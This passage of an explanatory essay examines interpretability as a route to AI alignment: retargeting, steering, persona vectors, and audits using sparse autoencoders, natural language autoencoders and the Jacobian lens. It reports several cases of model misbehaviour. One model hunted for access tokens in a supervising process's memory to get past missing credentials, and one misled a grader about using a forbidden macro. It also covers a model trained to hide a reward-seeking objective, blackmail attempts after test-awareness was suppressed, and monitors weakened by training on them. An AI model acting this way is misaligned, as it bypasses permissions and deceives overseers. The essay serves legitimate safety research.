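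He considers some of the remaining difficulties fairly straightforward. Developers would probably have to write the target in terms of the system's concepts, because they may not find it already represented in the system. They would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, or a misaligned system might appear before they retargeted it.

The larger difficulty is that the recipe removes the inner alignment problem but not the outer one, because someone still has to choose the target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a system may have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about, which would make that concept a risky target for a search that seeks out extreme cases.

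Either assumption could also be false. Wentworth finds some consolation in both cases, since a failure of natural abstractions would damage rival schemes too, and a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous. The second claim is a guess about what dangerous systems need, and it drew the most disagreement.

### General search or specialised heuristics

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah called the recipe an interesting baseline but preferred the complicated schemes, for two reasons. They don't need the model to contain a retargetable search, which he thinks the systems that matter will probably lack. They can also use weak interpretability tools that give only a partial reading of the model, which isn't enough for retargeting. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point to its opponent's neurons as evidence that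 the opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

Shah doubts the search assumption partly because it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which people still know little about. He also argues that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the selection happens when those plans are proposed, so changing the final comparison may have little effect. For example, a tutor that generates ten ways to charm a pupil and picks the most instructive one will still mostly charm the pupil rather than teach.

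Wentworth replied that search need not mean trying everything. A* is a standard algorithm for finding short routes. At each stage it explores the place *n* with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the length of the route so far and *h* is a heuristic, an estimate of the distance that remains. Shah knew the algorithm, and objected that its heuristics are specific to a goal, so that anyone who changed the goal would have to change the heuristic too. Wentworth's answer was that a system can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance. From the square (0, 0), that is 5 for a goal at (3, 4) and 10 for a goal at (6, 8), and nobody has to design anything new when the goal moves. The heuristic depends on the environment (a flat maze) much more than on the goal.

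Shah and Wentworth turned out to be picturing different systems. In one, the whole system is a single search for a single goal. Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill such a system with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, which is roughly what Wentworth had in mind, search is a subroutine that the system calls on one subproblem after another. Shah asked what there was to retarget in such a system, since a part other than the search must choose the subproblems.

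Wentworth would retarget only the "outermost call", the one that starts the search. For example, an AI tutor might call its search with the goal "please this pupil". To solve that, the search calls itself with "find an easier exercise", and then with "recall which exercises she has done". The developers would replace only the first goal, and the search would still generate the others. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it, although he was unsure where in the system its concepts would be located. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

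They disagreed about people in the same way. Shah expected that even someone with full editing access to an adult's brain could not easily retarget it. Wentworth expected this to work, because people take on new goals at work all the time. One of his colleagues had to build a prototype office, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and find housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But Wentworth conceded that most people mostly act out of habit, and that a person whose search was fixed on one target would be very unlike a normal human.

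Mini and colleagues' study of a maze network gives a little support to each side. Editing one activation often redirected the network, which looks like retargeting, but the edit may only have changed where the network represented the cheese as being. Edits worked less well away from the network's usual route, as one would expect if its route-finding had partly specialised in the places that training rewarded.

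Another commenter used the chess engine Stockfish to develop the argument about heuristics. Stockfish's search is general, but it is fast because it uses heuristics that estimate whether a move will help to win. If its goal were instead about its number of pawns, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

The loss could be very large because heuristics let a search look much further ahead with the same computation. If a player has 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. A heuristic that reliably discards all but three moves in each position reduces this to 3⁶, or 729. An engine that lost the heuristic would need a million times as much computation to search equally far ahead. On this view, a tutor that pursued pleasure for years of training would know many small signs that a joke is about to work, but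 few signs that an explanation is about to work.

One reply is that specialised systems like Stockfish aren't the ones people worry about. A system that can handle many unfamiliar tasks must have some general way of finding heuristics, and could use it on the new goal. The commenter answered that general systems are uneven too. People can devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, for example, but they are much better at seeking status. A retargeted system might therefore be safe but lose out to systems that nobody had retargeted. Whether this defeats the approach depends on how strong the competition is. If developers could retarget every powerful system, it might not matter that they all pursued human values rather inefficiently.

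The chess argument also doesn't rule out reading a search's target without editing it. A further comment pointed out that developers could restart training if they saw the wrong target, and the system would then learn the right heuristics along with the right goal. If the target settles early, they might not need to complete each run.

### Interpreting only the world model

Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, proposes doing without the search process. He argues that if researchers had tools to read and edit everything a system knows, they could align it even while its plans and values remained opaque.

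He expects the world model to be the easiest part to interpret. If natural abstractions exist, it should contain concepts that people recognise. It should also have a consistent format, because many other parts of the system have to read it. Researchers who worked out that format could then decode all the concepts together instead of one at a time. A shard's internals can be messy, because other parts of the system need only its output.

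Ruthenis suggests three ways to use a world model that researchers can read. They could fine-tune the system towards the concept they want instead of the shallow measures usually used for it. They could discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, which would avoid whatever aims the old policy had acquired. Or, if they understood agency better, they could write a search algorithm by hand and run it over the world model.

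These three methods avoid different problems. Fine-tuning the tutor on its own concept of understanding would be better than fine-tuning it on quiz scores, but the tutor might still learn to please pupils if pleasure and understanding went together in the training cases. A new policy would start without the old aim but could acquire it for the same reason. Only the handwritten search has a goal that developers set directly, but it would lack the shortcuts that made the tutor quick, and would be likely to find plans that exploit flaws in the concept of understanding. Ruthenis notes that a world model cut off from the rest of the system would also stop improving, though he expects that developers could fix this.

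All three depend on the system having a single world model to extract, and he cites evidence against this from ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome answers accordingly when asked about the tower. But it doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome, which it should if it kept its facts about Rome in one place. Edits to a fact about cheese likewise don't carry over to particular cheeses.

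Ruthenis considers three possibilities: current models have a unified world model that researchers haven't been able to see, only more capable systems will develop one, or there is no pressure to develop one. He thinks the truth is a mixture of the first two. His main argument is that facts from one domain often matter in another. A system that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use the argument to predict their moves or distract them, but only if it combines what it knows from both activities.

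This is a decent reason to expect some pooling in systems that plan across many domains. It doesn't show that the pooling will be complete, and experiments on today's models can hardly refute the idea if unity appears only in more capable systems. The fact-editing results are still a reason for developers to be cautious now, because an edit to the tutor's representation of which pupils understand fractions might change what it writes about those pupils without changing which exercises it chooses.

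### Steering

To steer a model, researchers choose a direction **d** in activation space and change the activation *h* along it while the model runs. Steering does not require a search process or a unified world model. Suppose **d** is the tutor's "pupil is confused" direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and the current activation is (4, 3). The strength of the feature is *h* · **d** = (4 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) = 4.8.

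| Change | Formula | New activation | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 units | *h* + 2**d** | (5.2, 4.6) | 6.8 |
| Remove the feature | *h* − (*h* · **d**)**d** | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |
| Fix it at 10 | *h* + (10 − *h* · **d**)**d** | (7.12, 7.16) | 10 |

The direction may come from an SAE's decoder. Researchers can also do without an SAE by running the model on two sets of text, one with the concept and one without, and subtracting the average activations:

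**d** = mean(*h* with the concept) − mean(*h* without it)

They then usually rescale the result. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect ends when the steering stops. To keep the effect, developers could add the same vector every time they run the model.

Anthropic tested whether adjusting a model's features could change its social biases. Increasing a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score. However, features that seemed to concern gender could also significantly change its age bias, which nobody would have predicted from the passages that activated them. Such side effects are a recurring problem with this approach. The best result came from a "neutrality" feature, which reduced nine kinds of social bias without much apparent harm to the capabilities that Anthropic tested.

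Steering also has to be judged against simply prompting the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the whole score zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and steering with SAE latents was far behind both.

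This result counts against the hope that SAEs would make models easy to control, but it bears less directly on changing their aims. Getting a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe changes the content of its output, and a prompt can do that by telling a cooperative model what to write. If an AI tutor that aims to please its pupils were prompted to help them understand, it might do so only as far as they enjoyed it. Steering could in principle act on a model that doesn't cooperate, but *AxBench* doesn't test that.

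### Persona vectors and steering during training

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the second set of average activations from the first. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Persona Vectors*, so that it required only a short description of the trait. They concentrated on malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two small open models.

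Fine-tuning the models on flawed data shifted their activations along these vectors, and the size of the shift was a good predictor of how strongly the trait appeared afterwards. Subtracting the vector after training weakened the trait but could also make the model less capable. Surprisingly, it worked better to add the vector while the model trained on the flawed data and remove it afterwards.

Suppose a model could most easily imitate the flawed data if its activations moved 3 units towards "sycophantic". Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters until they supply those 3 units. If researchers instead add the 3 units themselves by steering the model during training, the loss no longer pushes the parameters in that direction. When the steering stops, the model is about as sycophantic as it was before training, and it may still have learned other things from the data. If the researchers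 add only 1 unit, training still pushes the parameters to supply the other 2.

This method keeps a model from acquiring a trait, which is a smaller achievement than replacing an aim it already has. Researchers also have to know in advance which trait to guard against. The method might still be enough for the tutor. If its developers knew that their lessons rewarded pleasing the pupil as well as teaching her, they could supply the "eager to please" direction during training and hope that the model's parameters changed mostly in ways that improved its teaching.

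A more direct method would put features into the training objective, for example by penalising a model whenever its "deception" latent is active:

new loss = ordinary loss + β*z*

where *z* is the latent's code and β sets the size of the penalty. The trouble is that the model can lower *z* in two ways. It can stop deceiving people, or it can represent deception along some other direction that the latent doesn't detect. The loss is the same in both cases, and in the second the developers have also spoiled their detector.

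When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it used features to flag suspicious training episodes and sometimes corrected the problems it found, but it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked a tool for doing so because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active as it considered this. The solution was valid, but rewarding it might have taught the model to override restrictions that it represented as moral ones. Developers can fix such an episode without training on the feature that helped them find it.

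### The search for credentials

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes an attempt to change the model's behaviour through a feature. A user had asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign the change and reported this. The user replied that the model had done it before. The model then inspected the process that supervised it, searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials and tried to extract tokens from the supervising process's memory.

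An SAE feature for security risks and data leaks became active at the first inspection and grew stronger during the memory search. Another feature, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model proposed reading the memory with low-level tools. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic suspects that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

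Anthropic's researchers tried both suppressing and amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature on this transcript, generating many continuations at different steering strengths. Both reduced the search for credentials. Someone who saw only the label might have concluded that the feature was causing the unsafe behaviour and tried to suppress it, or taken it for a warning signal and amplified it.

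Amplifying and suppressing the feature had this effect in different ways. Amplifying it often made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. When the feature was suppressed, the model never seemed to consider inspecting the supervising process, and tried to finish the task by ordinary means. So the earlier, simpler account, that suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, doesn't hold for this episode. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misaligned actions more common, but stronger amplification made them rarer by producing refusals.

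Anthropic's explanation is that the feature has two roles. It brings the risky action to mind, and it also carries a negative connotation that can trigger refusal when it is strong enough. An invented formula shows how this could produce all the results. Let *z* be the strength of the feature, and suppose that it encourages the action by 2*z* and discourages it by *z*²:

tendency to act = 2*z* − *z*²

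If *z* is normally 1, the tendency is 1, and either suppressing the feature to 0 or doubling it to 2 lowers the tendency to 0. If *z* is normally 0.5, the tendency is 0.75, so raising *z* to 1 makes the action more likely and raising *z* to 2 makes it less likely. A researcher who tried only one strength in one situation could reach any of these conclusions.

As further evidence for the negative connotation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity was only 0.13 for the top three, so this is at most a hint, and the refusals are better evidence.

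A related experiment helps to explain why pleasant emotions made Mythos Preview more destructive. Researchers cut real transcripts just before a destructive action and let the model continue from there while they steered it. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made destructive actions rarer, as did persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". These vectors all made the model deliberate more, while steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less. In this setting, deliberation tended to make the model notice the risk.

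A feature's label describes when the feature is active. To learn its role, researchers have to intervene on it. They should both strengthen and weaken the feature, by several amounts and in several kinds of situation. If an unwanted action stops, they should also check what the model does in its place. For example, an AI tutor might stop flattering a pupil only because it now refuses to teach her, which wouldn't show that its aims had improved.

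Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so developers who found a good steering direction halfway through would have to test it again at the end. The experiments used early versions of Mythos Preview, in which the bad behaviour was more common. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports interpretability analyses which indicate that the model's successor, too, is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

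### Ordinary training as the alternative

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, and the methods for doing so have improved quickly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out safety fine-tuning with little human help. The agent reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias in other models, and did better than methods that don't adapt to their results.

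In a larger study published in August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents devise further training to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that for all ten, the agents found fixes that improved the relevant test scores without reducing the model's capabilities. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, and on models more than four times larger than those the agents had practised on.

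To compare the agents with people, Anthropic measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. For a model that started at 60 out of 100, that would mean final scores of 94 and 68. Anthropic attributes the agents' result to repeated testing. Being able to measure a method and try again is an advantage when good tests exist, and the tests here measured what the models did. The comparison was between automated and human researchers, so it doesn't show how much access to features would add.

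Mythos Preview allows a more direct comparison, because Anthropic had both tools. It changed the model's training several times in response to reckless behaviour, and believes the final version is greatly improved. Researchers had trouble tracing training's effects on this behaviour to particular features. In some cases a plain text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar actions. Developers can remove such examples without knowing anything about the model's internals.

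Training had also caused part of the problem. Anthropic found that the trained model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often than the version that had only learned to predict text, but was deceptive or destructive somewhat less often. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has declined across successive production models, and hypothesizes that better training environments are the reason. It also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment that severe.

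On present evidence, developers who can describe a bad behaviour and test for it should usually start with ordinary training. Deception benchmarks meet those conditions fairly well, but the tutor doesn't, because its developers' original problem was that pleasing pupils and teaching them earned almost the same reward. They could add the proud pupil with the wrong proof to the training data, along with every similar case they could think of. Intervening on the "eager to please" feature might generalise to the cases they couldn't think of, where more examples would not, provided they had first established what that feature does in the tutor.

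## Auditing a system through its internals

Suppose the developers have retrained the tutor, and it now explains the proud pupil's mistake instead of praising his proof. It may do so because it aims to help him understand, or because it has learned which cases the developers tend to check. An alignment audit investigates whether a system has aims that it doesn't state. Auditors also need to know whether the system behaves differently when it judges that it is being tested, because if it does, good behaviour in the audit reveals little about how it behaves in ordinary lessons.

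Auditors seldom know the right answer for a real system, so they can't easily tell a correct finding from a merely plausible one. One way to address this is to deliberately give a model an aim and see whether people who don't know about it can find it.

### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reuses the model and describes how it acquired the objective. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and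 an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on biases they had left out of the second stage. One could predict this from the hidden objective but not from a list of 47 odd habits, so the auditors had to find what the habits had in common.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three uncovered its objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Access to the weights and training data clearly helped, but because the successful teams had both, their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

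Later experiments used an AI agent as the auditor, which made it easier to vary the tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the invented documents. The SAE may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the model's aim. That would be little help in auditing the tutor, whose aim of pleasing pupils might come from thousands of ordinary rewards and not be described in any document.

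### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE describes an activation with latents from a fixed dictionary, and someone then has to interpret the latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target, the model researchers want to understand.

Researchers run the target on some text and record an activation *h* from one layer. The first model, called the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with *h* inserted where one token's input would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs, *z*. The second model, the activation reconstructor, reads only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

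loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its parameters to shrink the difference between its estimate and *h*. The verbalizer can't learn this way because no gradient passes through its choice of words. It learns by reinforcement instead, and its reward is higher the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilds *h* from its text. If it described a confused pupil and a bored pupil in the same words, the reconstructor would give the same estimate for both, and the error would lower the verbalizer's reward.

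Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions went on improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries that another model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement they also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far in its choice of words. They measure success by

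variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

NLAs capture about 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations after the preparatory training, and 60 to 80% once finished. Even a good description therefore leaves out at least 20% of the variation.

A high score could still come from a private code between the two models. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also got better at conveying facts that the researchers knew the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

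An experiment with rewards gives causal evidence. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the activation at the end of the reward instruction, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at that token made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

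### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text, and further training didn't reduce them. Most errors get the theme right but the details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true. The reconstructor also provides a weak check, because deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

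Readers can check a claim about the text against the text, but they can't check a claim like "the model suspects a trick" that way, and the error rate for such claims could be quite different. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may add details that usually accompany what it reads in the activation. For example, if the tutor's activation represented only "the lesson is going badly", the verbalizer might write that the tutor wants to placate the pupil. A linear probe does too little computation to add such details.

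Omissions are also possible, because a model may be unable to put some of what it represents into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted backdoor that can't describe its own trigger, even though other techniques can detect it.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs before it released Opus 4.6, and they were most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers could check in other ways. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish showed the same pattern. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies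 in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. This strongly supports their guess, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA descriptions are accurate.

Another case looked like deception. Researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much particular features influence an output, also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The evidence that it noticed is strong, but the conclusion that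 it hadn't planned to deceive relies on the absence of earlier references to deception, which the NLA may have missed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the planted objective, this time training both the NLA and an SAE on generic text without the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the NLA, and in less than 3% when they had other tools. SAEs revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

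That is a real improvement on SAEs, but a 15% success rate is still low. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰), but the auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right. Success also depended on the layer, and NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned about the fictitious study. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did so well that the NLA added nothing.

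### The Jacobian lens

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so it is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute and doesn't need a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses it to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

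A small change to an activation *h* in a middle layer alters the activations in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts and over all later positions to get one matrix *J* for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final ÷ ∂*h*

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the result and *W* is the model's last step, which turns final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single multiplication.

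Averaging across conversations helps separate a general disposition from an effect that happens to occur in one context. Suppose that strengthening one direction in the tutor raises the score for "confused" by 3, 2 and 1 in three conversations, for an average of 2. Strengthening another raises it by 3 in the first conversation and has no effect in the others, for an average of 1. The first direction is more likely to represent something the tutor could express as "confused".

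The words on the list can be steps in reasoning that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

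Gurnee and colleagues relate these results to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when many specialised processes gain access to it at once. They find that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25 at a time, play a similar role in language models. Together, these directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

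Some of the model's processing happens outside this workspace, which is important for auditors because the lens can miss it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace while the model handled a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its writing therefore depended on the passage's language but not on the direction that the lens reads. If training made flattery as automatic for the tutor as grammar, the tutor might flatter a pupil without the lens showing it.

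In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point to a similar gap in people, who often give fictitious accounts of how they reached a decision. They mention earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did so. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

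The lens detected the planted objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was a simple multiplication problem. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and a list of words doesn't show how they are related. "Reward" could appear because a model seeks reward, tries to ignore it, or was trained on a lot of text about it.

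A second planted model learned to cheat on programming tasks in stages. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in the lens's output after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement had rewarded any cheating. Reinforcement made the words more prominent, and later safety training made them less so. The lens picked up something relevant at each stage, but an auditor could not have determined from its output alone how far a model had gone from knowing about cheating to doing it.

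In one comparison, AI agents used either the lens or NLAs to judge 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6. Those with the lens did about as well as those with NLAs on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. One of the two was the Russian reply, where the lens showed no Russian-related words before "vodka". The comparison was biased towards NLAs because the answers treated as correct came from the NLA study.

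### Evaluation awareness

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and auditors can count those cases. To find suspicions that a model doesn't state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the verbalizer describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each Opus 4.6 response. They counted the model as aware of a test if a grading model judged that at least one description in the transcript referred to one. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, in which the model never stated any suspicion. The rate was below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

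NLAs suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, too, interpreted situations as tests more often than its written reasoning showed. In one training task that forbade macros, Mythos Preview used a macro and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions referred to the variable misleading a grader, but the model's output contained no such reasoning.

These percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. If the verbalizer mentioned a test by mistake in 0.1% of descriptions, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and 39% with 500. The measure is more useful for comparisons, which came out as expected. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, and steering the model towards or away from "this is a test" moved the rate in the right direction in all six evaluations where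 the researchers tried it. A score based on the Jacobian lens also largely agreed with the NLA, ranking a position the NLA had flagged above one it hadn't about 85% of the time. Both tools read the same model's activations, though, so they could share some errors.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it in the blackmail scenario by removing the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and related words from the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Statements by the model that it was in a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or about 7%. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, since in most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

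Removing "fake" takes away part of the model's ability to consider whether its situation is real, rather than convincing it that the situation is real. A model in a real company would still have that ability, so the 7% is not an estimate of what it would do there. Suppressing such words could also weaken a model's caution about things other than tests, since "fake" and "fraud" also appeared when Opus 4.5 recognised fabricated search results. The removal was probably incomplete too, because it covered only words that the researchers had listed, and most of a concept's representation lies outside the directions that the lens reads.

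The tutor's developers would have the same difficulty if they suppressed an "inspector" feature and the tutor began to flatter its pupils. This would show that its good behaviour depended partly on that feature, but they would still need to look at ordinary lessons to estimate how often it flatters pupils in them.

### From monitor to training signal

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the tutor's flattering replies and 5% of its honest ones. Out of 100 flattering replies and 900 honest ones, it flags 90 and 45. Two-thirds of those 135 replies are flattery, so developers can read them and look for whatever in the training data produced it. Developers with a monitor this good may also be tempted to train on it.

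If they instead penalise the tutor for every flag, they risk making the monitor less reliable, as with a penalty on a "deception" latent. The ten flattering replies that the monitor missed incur no penalty, so the flattery that survives training may be mostly the kind the monitor misses. The 90% detection rate was measured before this training and may no longer hold.

The usual precaution is to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for checking. Anthropic, for example, kept its features out of the training signal for Mythos Preview. This separation weakens if developers keep changing the training until the reserved monitor stops raising flags. They are then selecting by hand for models that the monitor doesn't flag, though more slowly than an algorithm would.

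Developers can change what a model represents without training on a reading of its internals. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the text of principled reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model summarised the work of an agent that had invented a software bug, and a grader scored each summary for dishonesty from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. The lens also showed more words such as "honestly" and "truth" before the model replied, and removing the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22. Because the training did not use the lens, the lens's reading is still fair evidence about what the training did.

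On a second test, which gave the model a role with hidden instructions to deceive users, the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the corresponding directions raised it only to 0.23, so part of the improvement must have come from something the researchers' list of words didn't cover.

### How much reliability to expect

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that researchers should not expect interpretability to show with high confidence that a very capable system isn't deceiving people. Current tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to measure how large those errors are. Showing that a network has no deceptive aim is also much harder than finding one that exists, because the aim could lie in whatever the tools fail to capture. Methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones.

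The results from 2026 mostly fit his argument. NLAs and the Jacobian lens found things that SAEs had missed. This is progress, but it also means that a clean result from SAEs alone would have been misleading. When either of the newer tools finds nothing, auditors can't yet say how likely it is that nothing was there.

Nanda expects neither interpretability nor studying behaviour to be highly reliable, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He doesn't conclude that researchers should rely on behaviour instead, since a capable system could behave well for the wrong reasons. He also values interpretability for explaining puzzling behaviour, as the NLAs did with the replies in Russian.

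A second layer of testing adds less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of systems with bad aims and an internal audit misses 30%. If the failures are independent, only 6% of such systems pass both. If every such system that passes the behavioural tests also passes the audit, 20% still get through and the audit adds nothing. Evaluation awareness is a reason to expect some independence. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the behavioural tests, but its activations may show that it recognised them.

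## Does understanding a system amount to aligning it?

Even if the tutor's developers could read every influence on its replies, the tutor might still have the wrong aim. The main objection to using interpretability for alignment starts from this possibility. It consists of at least six arguments, about choosing a target, replacing a bad aim, acting on a warning, combining safe parts, doing harm and wasting effort. They need separate replies because some would hold even if interpretability were perfect, while others depend on how researchers use it.

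### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

A doctor's diagnosis is necessary for some cures and helpful for many others, but it is not enough to cure a patient. A doctor who doesn't know which bacterium has infected a patient may prescribe an antibiotic that has no effect on it. Other patients recover with rest and don't need a diagnosis. Doctors can also diagnose some diseases exactly but have no treatment for them.

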